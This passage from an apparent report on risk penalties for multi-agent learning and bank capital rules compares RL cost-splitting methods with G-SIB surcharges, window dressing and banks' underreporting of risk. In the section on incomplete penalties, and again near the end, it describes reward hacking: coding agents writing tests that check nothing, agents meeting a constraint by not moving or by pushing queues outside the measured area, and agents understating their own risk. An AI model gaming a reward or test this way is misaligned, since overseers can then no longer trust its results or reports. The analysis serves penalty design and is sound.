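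### Dividing the cost of a joint violation

Researchers have trained agents on signals that resemble a contribution penalty. These signals commonly use expected shortfall, which *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, ranks as the second most frequent risk measure in the field. *RMIX* (2021), for example, uses expected shortfall but applies it to each agent's own estimated returns rather than to what the agent adds to the risk of the system.

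*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides a shared cost among the agents. In its motivating example, three robots push a load past an obstacle. If the load is about to hit the obstacle, one robot may need to push sideways while the other two keep going. Equal penalties give all three the same reason to change course, and the robots can get stuck.

The cost of an episode is its worst violation, for instance how far the load came inside the required clearance. Each time the violation reaches a new maximum, the method divides the increase Δc among the N agents:

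cost of agent i = N · Δc · zᵢ / (z₁ + … + z_N)

Here zᵢ is how strongly a small change in agent i's action at that moment would affect the worst violation of the episode. Zheng and colleagues calculate zᵢ by differentiating through the simulator. If the violation grows by 0.2 and the three robots' sensitivities zᵢ are 3, 1 and 0, their costs are 0.45, 0.15 and 0, which average 0.2. A weight on all these costs rises during training while the average violation exceeds a set budget.

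Each agent therefore gets an individual signal, but it is not a difference penalty. The sensitivity has a size but no direction, so a robot that pushes the load away from the obstacle can receive as large a share of the cost as one that pushes towards it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also point out that dividing the cost without changing its total does not guarantee the right gradient for the shared cost. Since the shares are relative, an agent's cost can also fall because another agent's sensitivity rises.

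Zheng and colleagues compared their method with three others. MAPPO trains only on the task reward, without the constraint. MACPO and MAPPO-L give all agents the same cost signal. They also tested four versions of their own method with an equal split. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agents reached the goal without any violation, averaged over six training runs. In the navigation task, four agents had to pass through two narrow openings and stay close enough to communicate.

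| Task | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-L | Best equal split | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load, one obstacle | 8.8 | 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 35.6 |
| Load, two obstacles | 2.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.2 |
| Load, three obstacles | 1.0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Navigation | 0.8 | 4.4 | 32.8 | 12.0 | 43.9 |

The equal split is the most informative comparison, because MACPO and MAPPO-L also differ in how they update policies. Individual shares helped a lot with one or two obstacles and in navigation. With three obstacles, all methods mostly failed, and the lead over MAPPO-L is so small that it could be due to chance.

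In the third task, traffic control, six agents decide how many vehicles may enter a shared city centre, which must not hold more than about 8,800. An equal split did at least as well as SafeDiSTL here. Agents with an equal split completed 79% as many trips as agents without a penalty, compared with 71% for SafeDiSTL, and both almost never exceeded the limit. The equal split may have done well because every district fills the centre in much the same way, so it matters little which one limits its traffic. The robots, which had different roles, benefited more from individual credit.

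These experiments do not test rare failures. Agents without a penalty violated the constraint in about 90% or more of the episodes in the first two tasks, so there were many examples to learn from. The method also averages the cost over episodes and gives no extra weight to the worst ones. It needs either a differentiable simulator or many more runs to estimate the sensitivities.

### Training on the system's tail risk

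*Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight to the worst cases. A microgrid is a small local power system, here with solar panels, a battery, a gas turbine and households. Three microgrids share a connection to the main grid limited to 900 kilowatts. If together they need more than that, some customers lose power.

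Each of the three agents has a critic that estimates the distribution of the agent's future returns rather than only their average. Another network combines these distributions into one for the system. The method averages the worst 10% of returns in that distribution, and all three agents learn from this one value.

| Method | Cost for the week (yuan) | Power cut in the worst 10% of cases (kWh) |
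|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 174,817 | 687 |
| MAPPO | 173,537 | 471 |
| New method, worst 50% | 175,953 | 163 |
| New method, worst 10% | 176,677 | 73 |

QMIX and MAPPO are standard methods that maximise average rewards. Compared with MAPPO, the new method reduced the risk by 84.5% and raised the cost by 1.8%. It reduced the risk by charging batteries and running turbines before the evening peak, even when this was not the cheapest choice at the time.

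The result shows that agents can learn from a shared signal to avoid rare shared failures, at least when there are only three agents. But the test is modest. Zhang and colleagues report one figure for each method, with no spread across training runs. They used 20 test scenarios, so if each is one possible week, the worst 10% is only two weeks.

The method computes the system's distribution as a weighted sum of the agents' distributions, percentile by percentile. This treats the agents' worst cases as if they always coincided, although the learned weights may correct for some of the error. The paper's convergence proof also treats the risk value as a baseline, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so by that argument the agents would maximise their average return, as MAPPO does. The lower risk probably comes from the estimated risk of the next hour, which the learning signal includes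 but the proof leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a Shapley value based on each microgrid's contribution to total cost and tail risk. They intend it for dividing the bill after training, to give every microgrid a reason to take part, so it does not affect what the agents learn.

### No direct test of the finance measures

Searches of research preprints found no study that trains agents on MES, CoVaR or DebtRank. One may exist, since the searches did not cover SRISK by name or work not available as preprints. Each of the studies above has some of the parts such a study would need.

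| Study | Individual signal? | Weights the system's worst cases? | Agents learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poledna and Thurner | Yes | No, expected loss | No, they only choose a lender |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, extreme events only | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | No, average violation | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

*Reinforcement Learning Policy Recommendation for Interbank Network Stability* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to recommend lending strategies to simulated banks. The learning objective is the long-term fitness of the whole banking system, so it does not isolate each bank's contribution.

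*CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, does make that separation. It holds a car responsible for the risk to itself and others that a safer action would have avoided, which is close to a difference penalty with the safer action as the reference. As with the agent that put out its own fire, the comparison must extend beyond the current moment. Otherwise, a car that has driven into a spot where every action is dangerous would bear little responsibility for the crash.

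A direct test would need few new tools. *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026) trains policies on randomly generated networks of 10 or 200 banks, and its code is public. Creditors in its model are repaid out of 80% of a failed bank's assets, a milder assumption than Poledna and Thurner's. A researcher could let each bank in such a network learn its own policy and compare a shared penalty with MES, DebtRank and a difference penalty. The banks would also need some ways to cheat for the test to be fair.

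### What agents do with an incomplete penalty

Trained models can exploit rewards that leave something out, as coding agents do when they write tests that check nothing. None of the training experiments above was designed to study this, but two of Zheng and colleagues' results show how it could happen with a risk penalty.

In the navigation task, one version with an equal split kept the agents in contact throughout 90% of episodes, the best result of any method. But the agents reached the target in only 13% of episodes and finished an average of 5.3 metres away, compared with 1.8 metres for SafeDiSTL. Agents can easily stay in contact without going anywhere. A contribution penalty has the same weakness if the reference action is to do nothing, because an agent can then always bring its penalty to zero by doing nothing. The task reward has to be large enough to make acting worthwhile despite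 the penalty.

In the traffic task, SafeDiSTL cut the time that vehicles spent in the city centre by 91%. The time they spent in the whole network rose by 3%, and they completed 29% fewer trips than without a penalty. The agents had moved the queues to the outer districts, where the constraint did not count them.

A difference penalty on crowding in the centre would not have prevented this, because its guarantee covers only the harm the designer included in the measure. It therefore helps to keep some measures of harm out of the penalty and use them as a check, like the figure for the whole network here.

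## Bank regulation: the score for the largest banks

The banks in Poledna and Thurner's simulation could respond to their tax only by choosing another lender. Real banks have more options, and since 2016 the largest have faced a comparable charge. International rules assign each a score for systemic importance and require those with high scores to hold extra capital.

A bank that scores at least 130 points is a global systemically important bank (G-SIB). The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, its rulebook chapter on the scoring method, starts from the externalities of institutions that seem too important to be allowed to fail. According to Pliszka and Schlam's *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, the extra capital G-SIBs must hold is meant to cover the additional risk from these banks and to give them an incentive to become less systemically important. Because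 of that incentive, the score works much like a penalty on a learning agent.

### From indicators to capital

The score has five categories of equal weight.

| Category | What counts |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, securities issued |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting, trading volume |
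| Complexity | Derivatives traded outside exchanges, assets that are hard to value, securities held for trading or sale |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and liabilities |

For each indicator k, the formula takes the bank's amount xₖ as a share of the total Xₖ for roughly the 75 largest banks in the world, and multiplies it by the indicator's weight wₖ:

score = 10,000 · Σ wₖ · xₖ / Xₖ

A bank with 5% of the world total for every indicator would score 500 points. Derivatives have a weight of 6.67%, so a bank with 5% of the world's derivatives gets 33 points for them.

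In the United States this is called method 1, and it uses twelve of the thirteen indicators. US G-SIBs must also calculate a second score, which the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the system, describes in detail. Method 2 multiplies dollar amounts by fixed coefficients cₖ, which the Federal Reserve derived from global totals for 2012 and 2013. It also replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding. This is money that a bank borrows for short periods, largely from other firms and big investors, and it can disappear quickly in a crisis. The bank may then have to sell assets at fire-sale prices, which causes losses for others. The formula is

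score = Σ cₖ · xₖ + 350 · F / A

where F is the bank's short-term funding, with the least stable sources counting most, and A is its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

| Score | Extra capital, method 1 | Extra capital, method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 3.0% |

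The percentages apply to risk-weighted assets. A US bank must meet the higher of its two requirements, usually the one from method 2. A bank that falls short faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

### A penalty on measured importance

None of the indicators measures a loss or shows what would happen to the system without the bank. The Federal Reserve describes the categories as correlated with systemic importance. A bank can therefore change an indicator without necessarily changing the risk.

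The score is also meant to reflect how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. In the three-agent example, C would keep the same G-SIB score if it made itself safe, because its size and its links to A and B would not change. Other capital rules are meant to address the probability of failure.

Because the capital requirement changes only between bands, a bank that lowers its score from 320 to 240 saves nothing, while one that goes from 230 to 229 saves capital worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, or €5 billion if those assets are €1 trillion. A learning agent with such a penalty would get no signal over most of the range. The US rules also cap the points for substitutability, which measures how hard a bank would be to replace, at 100. A bank reaches the cap with 5% of the global total, and above that level it gains nothing by giving up a little of its payments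 or custody business.

A bank can also avoid extra capital requirements by splitting. If a bank with a score of 240 split into two equal halves, each would score 120 and need no extra capital. Regulators might welcome the split, but the halves could still fail together if they kept the same kinds of assets.

The measurement date matters most for window dressing. Under the Basel rules, indicators that measure a stock, such as derivatives outstanding, use the value on the last day of the financial year. In the United States, nine of the twelve method 1 indicators use the value on 31 December. Payments and underwriting are totals for the year, and short-term funding is already a daily average.

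Suppose a bank has a score of 235, risk-weighted assets of €1 trillion and €40 trillion of derivatives, out of a global total of €632 trillion. To lower its score to 229 through derivatives alone, it would have to cut them by about €6 trillion, or 15%, for one day. This is less drastic than it sounds because derivatives are measured here by their notional amount, the sum on which the contracts' payments are calculated, which is usually far larger than what either side could lose.

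### Gaming or Christmas?

*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) reviews the earlier studies and adds the largest one so far. *Window Dressing and the Designation of Global Systemically Important Banks* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2023) recalculates the scores of EU banks from data for the quarter-ends on either side of the year-end, and finds that the G-SIBs' official scores were materially lower.

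A dip at year-end doesn't prove that banks are gaming the score. Their clients may do less business around the holidays. Many other rules use year-end figures, including bank levies, stress tests and contributions to the EU's fund for failing banks, so a bank could be window-dressing for one of those instead.

One way to deal with this is to compare G-SIBs with other large banks. Garcia and co-authors did so for the EU, and Berry, Khan and Rezende did so for the United States in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges* (2020). In both places G-SIBs cut back more than the other banks at year-end, and the difference grew after the capital requirement began in 2016. Pliszka and Schlam followed large banks from several countries over eight years. They found that G-SIBs reduced their exposures at year-end, and rebuilt them in the new year, about twice as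 strongly as other banks, which rules out a lasting reduction in risk.

But G-SIBs do more business than other banks in financial markets, where the seasonal pattern may be stronger, and they became subject to other new rules around the same time. Garcia and co-authors advise caution because of these differences.

The bands allow a better comparison, because a seasonal lull should affect a bank with a score of 225 about as much as one with a score of 280, but only the first is close to a higher requirement. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (2022), and Garcia and co-authors both found that European banks nearer to a threshold cut back more. Both groups warn that their data are limited.

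Bassi and co-authors had daily records of repos, which are short-term loans against securities. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs near a threshold reduced the repos that appear on their balance sheets and therefore raise their scores, but kept up the repos that don't appear there. G-SIBs further from a threshold kept up both. It's hard to think of a seasonal explanation for this difference, but the comparison covers only six banks, three in each group.

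### The Basel Committee's study

Naylor and colleagues had confidential quarterly data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to mid-2022. These banks account for 97% of the world's derivatives outside exchanges. For each bank and year, the study measures the dip at year-end as

[ (Q3 − Q4) + (next Q1 − Q4) ] / average of Q3 and next Q1

The formula adds the fall and the recovery, so a bank whose derivatives go from 40 to 34 and back to 40 gets (6 + 6)/40, or 30%, although they fell by 15%.

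The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that before 2016 all banks reduce their derivatives by 5% at year-end, and that afterwards banks near a threshold reduce them by 14% and banks far from one by 8%. Seasonal effects would explain the original 5%, and a new rule that affects all banks equally would explain another 3 points. The remaining 6 points are the effect of being near a threshold. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Naylor and colleagues report that they did before the rules came in, after accounting for differences in size, business model, capital and location.

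Naylor and colleagues conclude that the G-SIB rules cause about half of the year-end fall in derivatives, or roughly €30 trillion (5% of the global total). *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), a later summary, gives a range of 3% to 5%. For repos, they found an effect in the same direction but consider the evidence too weak for strong conclusions.

The pattern fits gaming very well. The banks that cut most expected to end up just below a threshold, and they did. Banks just above a threshold mostly made no such cuts. Naylor and colleagues suggest that these banks expected supervisors, who may move a bank to a higher band, to overrule a score that fell just below the threshold. Some G-SIBs are also subject to a national surcharge, and only the higher of the two surcharges applies. Banks whose national surcharge was higher had nothing to gain from a lower G-SIB score, and on average they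 window-dressed less.

The estimate of one half is less certain than the existence of the effect. For banks in the euro area's banking union, the data begin in 2014 and cover only two year-ends before the capital requirement. The study also bases a bank's expected distance from a threshold on its previous score, which may itself be the result of window dressing. Large banks trade many derivatives with each other, so when one cancels contracts, the amounts on its counterparties' books fall too. If some of those counterparties are in the comparison group, the study underestimates the effect.

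### The banks' reply

The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, disputes all this. Its *GSIB scores and window dressing* examines how US scores move around year-end and finds no "incontrovertible evidence" of window dressing. It suggests other causes for the movements, such as tax planning, accounting management, and the year-end renewal of contracts with customers and suppliers.

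These are reasonable explanations for part of the dip, and Naylor and colleagues attribute only about half of it to the G-SIB rules. But these explanations don't show why banks just below a threshold cut back more than others, or why the difference grew after 2016. "End-of-year accounting management" also comes close to describing window dressing. The Federal Reserve has observed that US banks' method 2 scores tend to cluster just below the upper limit of a band, especially at year-end. Nobody has incontrovertible evidence of what the banks intended, but a regulator doesn't need it to choose a measurement date.

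### Effects on capital and markets

According to Garcia and co-authors, window dressing lowered capital requirements for up to 13 EU banks between 2014 and 2020, and three of them avoided being classed as G-SIBs at all. Banks that mostly trade in financial markets benefited more, because they can shrink for a few days at year-end, which is harder for banks whose assets are mostly loans to households and businesses. A capital requirement that was meant to depend on systemic importance therefore depends partly on how fast a bank can move its positions.

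The harm to markets would exist even if every bank ended up with the right amount of capital. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate by Bassi and co-authors that EU banks' repo volumes fall by about 12.5% in the days before an ordinary quarter-end and by 25% at year-end. Clients who rely on these loans then find it harder to borrow. The quarter-end dips come mainly from another rule, a limit on banks' total borrowing relative to their capital. Several studies have found that the dips move prices in the repo market, and one by Munyan also found effects on bond markets and money market funds. A financial shock in the last days of December would hit the repo market just after the largest banks had reduced their activity there.

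So the charge can lead banks to act alike, much like the shared limits in the example with ten banks. Each bank's withdrawal does little harm on its own, but most banks are measured on the same day, so their withdrawals coincide. Banks in Canada and Japan have different financial year-ends, so any withdrawals they make come at other times. Staggering the dates for all banks would ease the strain on markets, but it would not make the scores more accurate.

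### When other banks shrink

Method 1 scores are shares of a total. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024), a consultation paper on window dressing, points out that when some banks artificially lower their scores, the scores of honest banks rise. The table shows this for derivatives, with amounts in trillions of euros. Bank P starts with 60, bank Q with 30 and all other banks with 510.

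| Derivatives at year-end | P's points | Q's points | Other banks' points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cuts | 66.7 | 33.4 | 567 |
| P cuts by a third | 46.0 | 34.5 | 586.5 |
| Everybody cuts by a third | 66.7 | 33.4 | 567 |

Q gains 1.1 points without doing anything, which could be enough to push it over a threshold. In the last row, all banks have reduced their business for a day, and the scores are the same as if none had. Each bank still has a reason to cut, because its score would be higher if it were the only one that didn't.

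Real improvements have the same problem. If every bank permanently cut its derivatives by a third, or doubled them, no bank's score would change. Method 1 can rank banks, but it can't show whether the system has become more dangerous. It also slightly weakens each bank's incentive to shrink, because a bank that shrinks also reduces the total. P has 10% of the total, so it gets only 90% of the score reduction it would get if the total were fixed.

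Uncertainty about what other banks will do probably adds to the window dressing. Naylor and colleagues note that the banks that cut most seem to aim comfortably below the threshold, in case their share turns out higher than expected.

The Federal Reserve chose fixed coefficients for method 2 so that a bank's score would depend only on the bank itself. This makes the score more like a difference penalty, in which other agents' actions cannot worsen the incentive. But fixed dollar coefficients become outdated because inflation and economic growth raise the dollar amounts each year. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight US G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their method 1 scores fell by 3%.

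The Federal Reserve therefore proposes to divide most of the coefficients by 1.2 and then adjust all of them each year for growth in US economic output. The annual adjustment brings back a denominator, but it seems sound because no single bank can influence US output much, and because the adjustment would not raise scores in a prolonged recession, when higher requirements could make the downturn worse.

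The factor of 1.2 is harder to defend. It comes from the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two methods, on the assumption that method 1 shows how systemic risk developed. But method 1 scores would stay flat even if all the world's largest banks had become more dangerous together. The comparison with method 1 therefore can't justify a cut of this size, though growth and inflation may well do so.

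### A score that falls when risk rises

The funding part of method 2 divides short-term funding by risk-weighted assets, so a bank can improve its score by taking more risk.

Suppose a bank has 200 of short-term funding and 1,000 of risk-weighted assets. It gets 350 × 200/1,000 = 70 points. It then sells 100 of government bonds, which have a risk weight of zero, and makes 100 of business loans, which have a risk weight of 100%. Its short-term funding and total size stay the same, but its assets are riskier and harder to sell in a crisis. Its score nevertheless falls to 350 × 200/1,100 = 63.6, because its risk-weighted assets have risen to 1,100.

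If this lowers the bank's total score from 333 to 327, its surcharge drops from 2.0% to 1.5%. Suppose the other rules require capital of 7%. The bank's total requirement still rises, from 90 (9% of 1,000) to 93.5 (8.5% of 1,100), because the other rules respond to the riskier assets. But because the score has crossed a threshold, the loans require only 3.5 of additional capital instead of 9.

The formula uses averages over the year for both funding and assets, so a bank has to hold the riskier assets for months to benefit, whereas window dressing is temporary. Averaging prevents temporary changes, but the harmful change here is a lasting one. A trainer who tests a penalty only for inconsistent behaviour, such as agents that act differently when measured, would miss this fault.

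The same formula also penalizes a bank for becoming safer. If the bank reduces its risk-weighted assets and keeps its funding the same, its score goes up.

### The 2026 proposal

The Federal Reserve published its proposal in March 2026 and withdrew an earlier one from 2023. Besides the new coefficients, the new proposal would change the formula in three main ways.

It would use averages in place of year-end values. For derivatives, claims on other financial firms, debts to them, and securities held for trading or sale, G-SIBs would use averages of daily values. The bank that saves about 6 points by cutting its derivatives by 15% would save only about 0.1 points if it made that cut for the last four of 250 trading days, because its daily average would fall by only 0.24%.

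Some evidence suggests that averaging works. For the limit on total borrowing, EU banks could use quarter-end figures, while banks elsewhere had to average daily ones. According to Naylor and colleagues, Aldasoro and co-authors found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets significantly more at quarter-end than the others did.

For other indicators, including foreign claims and liabilities, the Federal Reserve proposes averaging monthly values to save banks the cost of daily ones. Most of these indicators would be hard to reduce for a single day. But foreign claims and liabilities include repos with foreign counterparties, which a bank could reduce on the twelve dates used in the average. The Basel Committee warned in 2024 that if only a few indicators use daily averages, window dressing may move to the rest.

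The proposal is also less strict for large banks that aren't yet G-SIBs. They would average four quarter-end values, because the Federal Reserve considers their incentive to manage the figures more limited. That is true of most of them, but a bank with a score of 125 has a lot to lose by reaching the G-SIB threshold of 130, and it could still stay below by briefly lowering its figures at the end of each quarter. One option in the Basel Committee's consultation would have required frequent averages from banks close to the threshold as well.

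The second change would replace the method 2 bands of 100 points with bands of 20 points.

| Method 2 score | Present surcharge | Proposed surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 185 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 229 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 230 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 329 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 330 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Crossing a threshold would then raise a bank's surcharge by 0.1% of its risk-weighted assets instead of 0.5%. A bank in the middle of a current band gains nothing from modestly reducing its score, but would then have a reason to do so. This would clearly be better for a learning agent, since small improvements would earn small rewards. But narrow bands wouldn't stop window dressing without the averages, because every bank above the lowest band would be within 20 points of a lower surcharge. The Federal Reserve would keep the wide bands of method 1 to stay consistent with other countries.

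The third change would remove risk-weighted assets from the funding score and multiply the amount of short-term funding by a coefficient. Swapping bonds for loans would then leave the funding score unchanged. The Federal Reserve would also reduce funding's share of total scores from about 30% to about 20%, the share it intended in 2015. The share has been higher than intended because the Federal Reserve had little data when it set the factor of 350.

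### Banks for and against

Volkova (2026) reports in *Clash of titans* that JPMorganChase and Bank of America raised concerns about removing the denominator, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the change.

The reason is probably how the change would divide the points. Suppose a large lender has 300 of short-term funding and 1,500 of risk-weighted assets, and a smaller investment bank has 150 and 500. When the score uses the ratio of short-term funding to risk-weighted assets, the lender gets 70 points and the investment bank gets 105. If the score used only the amount of funding and the total stayed at 175 points, the lender would get 117 and the investment bank 58.

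The ratio measures how much a bank depends on funding that might disappear, which affects how likely it is to get into trouble, while the amount indicates how large the fire sale could be if it does. Since the G-SIB score is meant to measure the damage from a failure, the amount fits its purpose better. Using the amount also removes the reward for adding risky assets. The Federal Reserve mentions a ratio to total assets as an alternative, which would remove the reward for swapping bonds for loans, but a bank could still lower its score by growing.

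Lobbying is another way for a bank to lower its score without lowering its risk. Learning agents in a simulator can't argue with the trainer about the formula, and a trainer who finds a fault can fix it before the next run. Regulators take much longer to fix faults. The Basel Committee called window dressing "unacceptable" in 2018, proposed using averages in 2024, and published its final amendments in October 2026, together with a new consultation on the scoring method (Basel Committee, 2026).

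The current US rules still applied at the start of December 2026. On 1 December, EconoTimes reported in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the new rules. A day later, Walker (2026) reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six US banks faced higher surcharges under the US rules than under the Basel method, and that the reforms could narrow the gap.

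## Bank regulation: internal risk models and published stress tests

For the G-SIB score, banks report amounts such as the derivatives they hold, and regulators calculate the rest. Two other capital rules give banks more influence over the measurement or more knowledge of it. One lets banks estimate their own risk, and the other relies on the Federal Reserve's annual stress test. The Federal Reserve kept many details of its stress-test models secret until it published them in October 2025.

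Both rules measure how much a bank itself could lose, not how much it adds to the risk of the system. Barr (2025) points out in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the stress test leaves out the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble together. These rules therefore can't show whether a charge on systemic risk makes a system safer. But a bank can understate its own risk or exploit a known formula no matter whose losses the formula counts, so those lessons should also apply to systemic-risk charges.

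### How banks came to measure their own risk

The first Basel accord of 1988 sorted loans into a few broad classes. Almost any loan to a company required capital equal to 8% of the loan, however likely the company was to default. A bank could therefore lend to riskier companies at higher interest rates without needing more capital. Regulators wanted requirements that followed risk more closely, and the banks had the data to estimate it. A 1996 amendment let banks use their own Value-at-Risk figures to calculate capital for trading losses, and the Basel II accord of 2004 let them use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default. Supervisors approve the models, and a fixed formula converts the estimates into a capital requirement.

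A bank might hold €100 million of company loans that run for two and a half years, with 45% lost if a borrower defaults. The Basel II formula requires €9.2 million of capital if the bank estimates a default probability of 2% a year, and €7.4 million if it estimates 1%. The lower estimate reduces the required capital by a fifth, and with so few defaults it takes years to find out which estimate was right.

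Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), study loans in Germany, where banks switched to internal models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own model and others under fixed weights. The models' default estimates, which set capital requirements, were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Loans made under the model-based rules also defaulted more often than the others, although they required less capital. A recession, which can make honest forecasts look too low, should have affected both groups of loans, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under their own models, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

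Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), compare banks that share a syndicated loan, each of which estimates the borrower's probability of default. Because the borrower is the same, any difference between the estimates must come from the banks. In US supervisory data, banks with less capital gave lower estimates than their partners. Across a portfolio the difference was as large as 1 percentage point, which could raise the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by up to a third, for instance from 9% to 12%. The link with capital was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to judge. The comparison shows that estimates varied with banks' incentive to report lower risk, though not which bank was right about a borrower.

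Trading risk is easier to check because a bank has a trading result every day. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts how often losses at large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe exceeded the banks' own 99% Value-at-Risk between 2002 and 2012. An accurate figure should produce about 0.6 such breaches per quarter. When a bank's capital ratio fell by one standard deviation, it had more than one additional breach in the following quarter. Sudden turbulence could both reduce capital and cause breaches, so the paper also uses a jump in the Basel penalties that changes how much a bank gains by understating its risk. Banks underreported more when they had more to gain. Underreporting was also most frequent when systemic risk was high, which is when regulators most needed accurate reports.

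### When understating pays

Under the Basel rules of that period, a bank needed capital of about three times its reported Value-at-Risk. If its losses exceeded the reported figure on five or more days out of 250, the multiplier rose in steps, up to a maximum of four. Suppose a bank's results follow a normal distribution and it reports half of its true Value-at-Risk. Its losses will exceed the reported figure on about 31 days a year, which raises the multiplier to four, but its required capital will be only about twice its true Value-at-Risk, a third less than if it had reported accurately.

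A supervisor would notice 31 breaches and could reject the model. That threat, rather than the formula, deters large understatements of risk. Small ones are harder to catch. A bank that understates its risk by 10% can expect 4.5 breaches a year instead of 2.5. It still has fewer than five in about half of all years, and on average it needs about 4% less capital. A learning agent that chose its own reports under this formula would soon discover that understating its risk lowers its capital requirement.

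A charge can be designed so that an agent minimizes its average charge by reporting its risk honestly. The earlier formula for expected shortfall, a threshold plus a multiple of the average excess, is smallest when the threshold is the true Value-at-Risk. A designer can therefore let the agent report the threshold and, at the 1% level, charge it that threshold plus 100 times any loss beyond it. If losses follow a standard normal distribution, the average charge is 2.7 for an honest report and 7.2 for a report of half the true figure. Overstating the figure also raises the average charge. The drawback, as with rare audits, is that most of the extra charge falls on a few days with very large losses.

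Estimates can also be biased even if no one makes a false statement. Suppose a bank builds ten reasonable models whose errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 20%, and submits the one with the lowest risk estimate. On average, that model understates the risk by 31%. A training process that keeps whichever self-estimate earns the lowest penalty introduces the same kind of bias. Where a trainer can calculate an agent's risk from observed outcomes, doing so is safer than relying on the agent's own estimate.

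### From a recession to a capital requirement

In the stress test, the Federal Reserve does most of the estimating. Every year it invents a severe recession in which unemployment rises to at least 10% and house and share prices fall, and it projects each large bank's losses and income through it. Since 2020 the result has set part of the bank's capital requirement, the stress capital buffer. As the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula,

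buffer = max( largest projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends, 2.5% )

Suppose a bank has capital of 12% of its risk-weighted assets, the stress test projects a low of 9.2%, and the bank plans to pay out 0.6% in dividends. Its buffer is 2.8% + 0.6% = 3.4%, on top of the basic minimum of 4.5% and any G-SIB surcharge. If the projected fall were only 1.2 percentage points, the buffer would be at its floor of 2.5%, and becoming safer would not lower it further. According to *Stress Testing* (2024) by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, only about a dozen banks had results above this floor.

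Like SRISK, the buffer estimates what a common crisis would do to a bank's capital and leaves out the losses the bank causes at other banks.

Banks with large trading businesses also face a global market shock, a list of thousands of sudden price changes. The Federal Reserve publishes the list, but each bank calculates the resulting loss with its own models, so part of the measurement still comes from the banks.

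### The rule of September 2026

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve promised to open its stress test models to public comment. Banking groups still sued it that month, but later paused the lawsuit because of the promised reforms. On 24 October 2025 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to propose the changes, as GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports. Barr cast the only vote against. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) invited comment on full documentation of the models, and proposed that the board publish this documentation every year and seek comment on scenarios and on material changes to the models.

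The board froze the banks' buffers until 2027 while it considered the comments. The Federal Reserve (2026) still ran the test in June, and all 32 banks stayed above their minimum requirements, but the results had no effect on capital. The board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1 with Barr opposed (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

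The rules are largely the same as the proposals, reports 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. They have three main parts:

- The Federal Reserve will seek comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models.
- Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.
- From 2028, the buffer will depend on the average of a bank's last two results.

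The Federal Reserve expects the changes to reduce year-to-year movement in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Arithmetic supports the estimate of half, since averaging two years' results halves the typical yearly change if results vary independently from year to year.

### The case for publication

The legal argument is that a bank has a right to know the rules that bind it. The Bank Policy Institute compares secret models to a speed limit that a hidden algorithm sets and drivers can't see. Six trade associations, in a letter published by SIFMA (2026), argue that administrative law and constitutional due process both require the Federal Reserve to disclose the models and take comments. Bowman (2025), the Federal Reserve Board's vice chair for supervision, adds in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*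 that the old system had no meaningful way to appeal. A learning agent has no such rights, so this argument doesn't apply to training, but it explains why a regulator can't simply copy what a trainer would do.

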